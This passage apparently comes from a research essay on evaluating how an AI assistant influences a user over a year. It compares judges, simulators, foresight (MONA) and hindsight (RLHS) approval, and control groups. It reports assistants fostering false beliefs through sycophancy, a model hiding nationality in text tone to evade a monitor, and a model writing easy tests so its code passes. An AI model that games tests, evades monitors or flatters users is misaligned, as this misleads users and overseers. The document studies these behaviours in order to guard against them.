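Outsiders may also notice things that participants miss. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, users often asked for confirmation of a belief, received it and then built on it, so the distortion grew. Each step may seem natural to the user, but someone who reads the first and last messages together can see how far the belief has moved. Users also gave higher ratings than average to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs, but low ratings to those in which they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. The low ratings are partly explained by the researchers' method, which identified such cases through expressions of regret. Still, the difference suggests that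 participants can report a message they regret much more easily than a false belief they still hold.

These distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. A reader who has never met the nurse's manager can't check whether he is a narcissist, but can reasonably object to the assistant's certainty, because the assistant hasn't met him either. This kind of judgment needs little context from outside the chat, and the nurse's happiness with the move doesn't affect it.

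### Experts, relatives and language models as judges

An expert panel is the natural choice for questions with professional standards. A careers adviser could tell whether the assistant had overlooked the day ward, and a housing specialist could check its advice about the tenancy. Experts also know which personal facts to ask about, which is why Kempermann and colleagues had professionals rank such facts by their importance for safe advice. But experts in a subject don't necessarily know what a particular user wants, as the Carebot study showed. They might also agree because they share their profession's assumptions, for example that a nurse should put her career first.

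Friends and relatives know much more about the nurse's life outside the chat. Her sister may remember how she talked about her job before she had the assistant and have noticed when that changed. Relatives are therefore valuable witnesses, but they are less reliable judges. When relatives are asked to predict a patient's wishes, they are right only about two thirds of the time. Friends and relatives also often have interests of their own. If the nurse moves away, for example, her sister loses a companion and a friend in the new city gains one. A developer could ask them what they saw and when, then let someone with less at stake judge the interaction.

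Language models can read long records more cheaply than any human panel could. Sharma and colleagues used them to screen 1.5 million conversations, then had a stronger model grade the relevant ones' potential for harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe". The first screening stage also discarded about one in ten of the conversations it should have passed on.

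Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, which is the bigger limitation for the nurse's case. Her year would appear as 156 records, and slow influence might leave nothing worth flagging in any of them. Users may also regret something weeks later and never tell the assistant, so the researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound.

A model can also read the whole interaction and still miss what matters. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* examined ten cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early. Two judge models passed all ten, but the benchmark's scoring failed them all. A similar mistake in the nurse's case would be to approve a helpful conversation in which the assistant got her to resign before her new licence had arrived. Ariel and Laban also found that judge models agreed with human raters less than the raters agreed with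 one another about whether comfort had displaced help.

Length causes practical problems too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used GPT-4o to label nearly 135,000 conversations by features such as topic and the user's relationship with the AI. On a sample, human annotators agreed with one another 83.8% of the time on average, and the model matched the final human label 76.8% of the time. But the study left out some of the longest conversations because they exceeded GPT-4o's input limit. Newer models can read much more at once, but a developer would still need to test them on records as long as the nurse's. Good results on short conversations don't show that a model can connect a remark in February with a decision in November.

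## Which evaluation designs reduce these problems, and at what cost?

A developer can avoid some problems with long records by never judging a whole year at once. Other designs set the standards before the year begins, change when the evaluator gives a verdict, or keep some people away from the AI.

### Short segments with fresh data

The worst-case bound on a simulator's errors grows with the square of the number of turns, so splitting a simulation into shorter segments lowers the bound sharply. If one reply in a hundred is wrong, the bound for 100 turns is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If the developer instead runs ten segments of ten turns and starts each from fresh data about the real person, the bound is 1 per segment and 10 in total. In the nurse's case, if the first mistake makes every later turn wrong until the next restart, a simulator restarted before each of her 156 conversations would get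 about 83 turns wrong over the year, compared with 1,461 in one unbroken run.

Restarting also limits persona drift. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that simulators expressed their assigned persona less strongly at turn 18 than at turn 6. Consistency training, like that of Abdulhai and colleagues, can also reduce drift, but it can't supply information about what has happened to the real nurse since January.

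Every restart starts with whatever influence the assistant has already had on the nurse, so this design misses slow influence, as a stepwise baseline does.

The developer could add up the weekly effects instead of checking each one separately, but the errors add up too. If each weekly estimate is off by about one point in a random direction, the total will typically be off by √52, or about 7 points. If every estimate is 0.3 points too low, the total will be 15.6 points too low, which is more than half of the assistant's 26 points. If some of the effects fade, the sum will be too high.

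Another option is to update the simulator only with events that the assistant clearly didn't cause. A March update, for example, would add that the nurse has a new manager but keep her January views about work.

### Standards written in advance

The nurse could instead set the standards in January for judging the year. She might write that the assistant must tell her the downsides of any plan, that she shouldn't resign before her new licence arrives, and that she wants to live within an hour of her sister. In December, a held-out evaluator checks the record against her list. Nobody has to simulate the year, and the assistant had no influence on the standards.

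Medicine has tried something similar with *advance directives*, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The method depends on their wishes staying the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, covering 5,711 patients, that recorded such wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes at some point. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their wishes rose by about seven percentage points with each additional interview.

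This may make patients' wishes look less stable than they are, because the review counted anyone who changed even once. If passing moods gave a patient a 10% chance of departing from her first answer at each later interview, her chance of counting as unstable would reach 47% after six of them. But mood is probably not the whole explanation. Murali and colleagues also found that changes were linked to patients' health and to how well they understood their prognosis, so some patients may have changed their minds for good reasons.

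Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on extending life stayed stable in 61% of cases, and the importance they placed on comfort in 86%. The nurse's standards for the assistant's conduct, such as telling her the costs, would probably outlast her wishes about where to live. Those standards are also easier to check, but checking them reveals less about whether the move was good for her.

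If she drops a standard during the year, the list alone can't show whether she learned something or the assistant wore her down. A developer could ask similar nurses who don't use the assistant to write and review their own lists. If 20% of them stopped wanting to live near family, compared with 45% of the assistant's users, the extra 25 percentage points would be evidence that the assistant influenced its users as a group, but not that it influenced any particular nurse. Keeping every dated version of her list would also help an evaluator know which conversations to read if the January and December versions lead to different verdicts on the move.

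### Approval before the consequences

Two papers from January 2025 give nearly opposite advice about when an evaluator should judge an AI's action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want a verdict before anyone sees the consequences. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA instead trains the AI to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

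r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The AI can still learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

Suppose the assistant encourages the nurse in March to resent her manager, so in June she welcomes its advice to resign. Training on approval over the whole year would reward the March message for her gratitude in June. Under MONA, the reward for that message depends only on the overseer's assessment of it in March.

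Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then made its decision from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to performance, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

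In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were too easy, so its programs passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, its programs scored lower in training but did better on the unseen tests. Both experiments had only two steps, though the same pattern also appeared over longer sequences in a simple grid world.

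MONA does not stop an AI from exploiting a single step. The MONA paper states that the method can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval immediately. Like path-specific objectives, it also doesn't remove the influence of a year of agreeable replies. If the nurse is the overseer, the assistant has already influenced her by the time she gives her approval in June. A held-out overseer would avoid this, but would have to predict what is useful to a person they don't know. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and the paper says it is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

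### Verdicts after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation") that evaluators should see the consequences of advice before rating it. People who rate advice right away have to predict how it will turn out, so the AI can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. In RLHS, a simulated user acts on the advice, another model simulates what happens next, and then an evaluator gives a rating. If the model simulating the outcome never sees how the AI promoted its advice, the AI can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, even if the simulation isn't perfectly accurate.

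The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, with a language model as the evaluator. Then 200 people each used one of the versions. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and learned whether the product met it only after buying. Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

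| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so immediate ratings would have hidden nearly all of the difference between them. This is good evidence that hindsight ratings help when an AI distorts what people expect. But the shoppers learned the outcome within the same session, and they had no reason to stop wanting 8K resolution. The theory behind RLHS also treats the person's underlying preferences as fixed.

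The nurse's preferences may change along with her expectations. If she rates the advice in December, after living with the results, the developer is again relying on an influenced nurse's judgment of her own life. If the developer shows her a simulated year in January, her preferences are still uninfluenced, but the simulator's errors can compound over that year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

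Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight brings back the incentive to plan around the evaluator. In their loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome when a fixed copy of the decision-maker acted on each summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because that led the copy to the rewarded decision. The same problem could arise in RLHS, which this experiment didn't test, since the simulated user's choice also depends on what the AI has written.

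Hindsight therefore suits questions where the standard for judging the answer doesn't change, such as whether the nurse's flat cost what the assistant had said it would. Foresight is safer for advice that could change what she wants, provided the overseer knows enough about her.

### A group kept without the AI

If people are randomly assigned to go without the assistant, their views will change over time, on average, as the users' views would have changed without it. These people can therefore serve as held-out evaluators if they read accounts of the users' lives.

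People can change a lot on their own, even within a month. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 points in the control group. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have made the chatbot's effect look almost four times as large as the 2.58-point difference between the groups.

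The chatbot's advantage was smaller after a month than after a week. In the trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), by contrast, the treatment group's advantage in positive feelings grew from 0.23 standard deviations at week 4 to 0.33 at week 6. A result at one point in time is therefore a poor guide to later results, and developers need to measure at several points.

Evaluations also need to measure more than users' opinions of the AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day, such as relationships and career decisions. People with the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than people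 with the neutral AI did, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Keeping people away from AI is expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid participants $80 to avoid AI assistants for two weeks, and 81% of those who finished complied fully. At the same rate, three months would cost $520 per person. Their participants were regular users, so they could not serve as uninfluenced judges. Results from new users may not apply to established ones, because in the same experiment giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

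### Testing a simulator at each horizon

A group without the AI also provides real answers to test a simulator against. Suppose researchers recruit nurses who have never used an AI assistant, record each nurse's views and circumstances in January, and give a randomly chosen half the assistant for three months. The simulator receives only the January records and a description of the experiment. Before each survey, it predicts how much each nurse would want to leave her job with and without the assistant. It also predicts what she would think of one colleague's move, after reading the same written account of it as every other nurse.

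| Horizon | What the researchers compare | Error that would disqualify the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| One week | How often real and simulated nurses change their answers, and what the simulated ones report about their lives before January | The simulated nurses change their answers much more or less often, or their pasts depend on whether they have the assistant |
| One month | Predicted and real answers from the nurses without the assistant | The predictions are no closer than each nurse's own January answers |
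| Three months | The predicted and real differences between the two groups, in the wish to leave and in verdicts on the colleague's move | A predicted difference has the wrong sign, or is wrong by more than half of the real difference |

Each test includes the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues use the check on the nurses' pasts. The final test scores the effect directly because accurate answers don't guarantee an accurate effect.

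The effect comes last because slow influence is hard to detect early. In the running example, the assistant has added 0.5 points after one week, 2 after four and 6.5 after thirteen. Suppose nurses who gave the same answer in January typically differ by 12 points later. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 9,000 nurses per group at one week, 560 at one month and 50 at three months. Distinguishing a 6.5-point effect from one half as large would take about 210 per group. A one-week trial that finds no influence is therefore very weak evidence that there would be none over a year.

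Existing tests suggest that many simulators would struggle. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used a survey that asked people about politics twice, ten days apart. Developers often make simulated people more varied by adding randomness or invented life stories. With one model, people simulated this way changed their opinions about twice as much as real people did. Such a simulator would fail the one-week test, and its random answers could be mistaken for the person's own drift.

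In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026), language models played 300 employees over six workdays and reported states such as engagement and trust. The 34 models that completed the task got the direction of known relationships right 84.3% of the time on average, but most did not reproduce how these states rise and fall together within one person. The researchers compared the models with published averages, so even a perfect score would show only that the simulated employees behaved like employees in general.

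In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested predictions over a much longer period, using a study that had surveyed the same Americans since 1986. They had 35 open models predict people's 2019 answers from their earlier ones, and the best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimated that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. Better systems may exceed this, since the models tested had at most 70 billion parameters and no training as assistants. The survey is well suited to measuring own drift because 2019 came before AI assistants like the nurse's were common.

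Researchers should also check that their test can detect a bad simulator. When Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to favour one agent, none of three earlier sets of quality measures detected the bias. In the nurses' trial, researchers could include a simulator told to side with the assistant. If it passed, they would know the test was too weak.

A simulator that passes at one month can be trusted only for a month, and only with assistants like the one in the trial. To check it over a year, the developer would have to keep the second group without AI for that long, and by then the group could judge the assistant directly. The simulator would still be useful for testing later versions of the assistant more cheaply.

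### Withholding a verdict

When nobody has tested a simulator on interactions of the relevant length, a developer can run several simulators and accept a verdict only if they all agree. Suppose three simulators each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. The developer therefore gets a verdict in 52% of cases, and about 1.5% of those verdicts are wrong.

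Simulators trained on similar text are unlikely to be so independent. Suppose each is still wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared misconception misleads all three. They now agree more often than independent simulators would, in 73% of cases, but their agreement is much less reliable, since about 14% of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

Bang and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in three models from different developers, all of which made simulated people fit stereotypes too closely. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and their political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. If the nurse's record made her look ambitious, several simulators might all predict that she would welcome any move that helped her career, and fail to account for how much she wanted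 to stay near her sister.

Disagreement among the simulators is more informative than agreement. It may mean that they lack a fact about the person they are simulating, or that her verdict has no definite answer. In either case, the developer should consult people rather than count the lack of a clear verdict as approval. Otherwise, training could favour advice that confuses the simulators. Consulting people will also cost more over longer periods, because simulators have more opportunities to diverge over a year than over a week.

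None of these designs deals with all four of the main problems, so a developer would have to combine several.

| Design | Compounding error | Own drift | Undefined comparisons | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short segments | Greatly reduces it | Follows it, but mixes it with induced change | Mostly avoids them by asking about small steps | Reduces it with fresh data |
| Advance standards | Avoids it | Ignores it unless the person revises the list | Avoids them for the AI's conduct, but not for how life turns out | Leaves out whatever nobody foresaw |
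| Foresight approval | Avoids it, since nobody simulates the year | Matters little when a held-out overseer judges each step | Mostly avoids them | Remains a serious problem for an overseer who doesn't know the person |
| Hindsight verdicts | Can bring it back if the outcomes are simulated | Does not separate it from induced change | Leaves them when preferences change | Reduces it by showing the results |
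| Group without the AI | Avoids it when the group judges, and measures it when the group tests a simulator | Removes it on average | Leaves them, since the judges have not lived the other life | Remains when the group judges strangers |
| Withholding verdicts | Catches it when simulators diverge | Misses errors that all the simulators share | Flags some of them | Misses facts that all the simulators lack |
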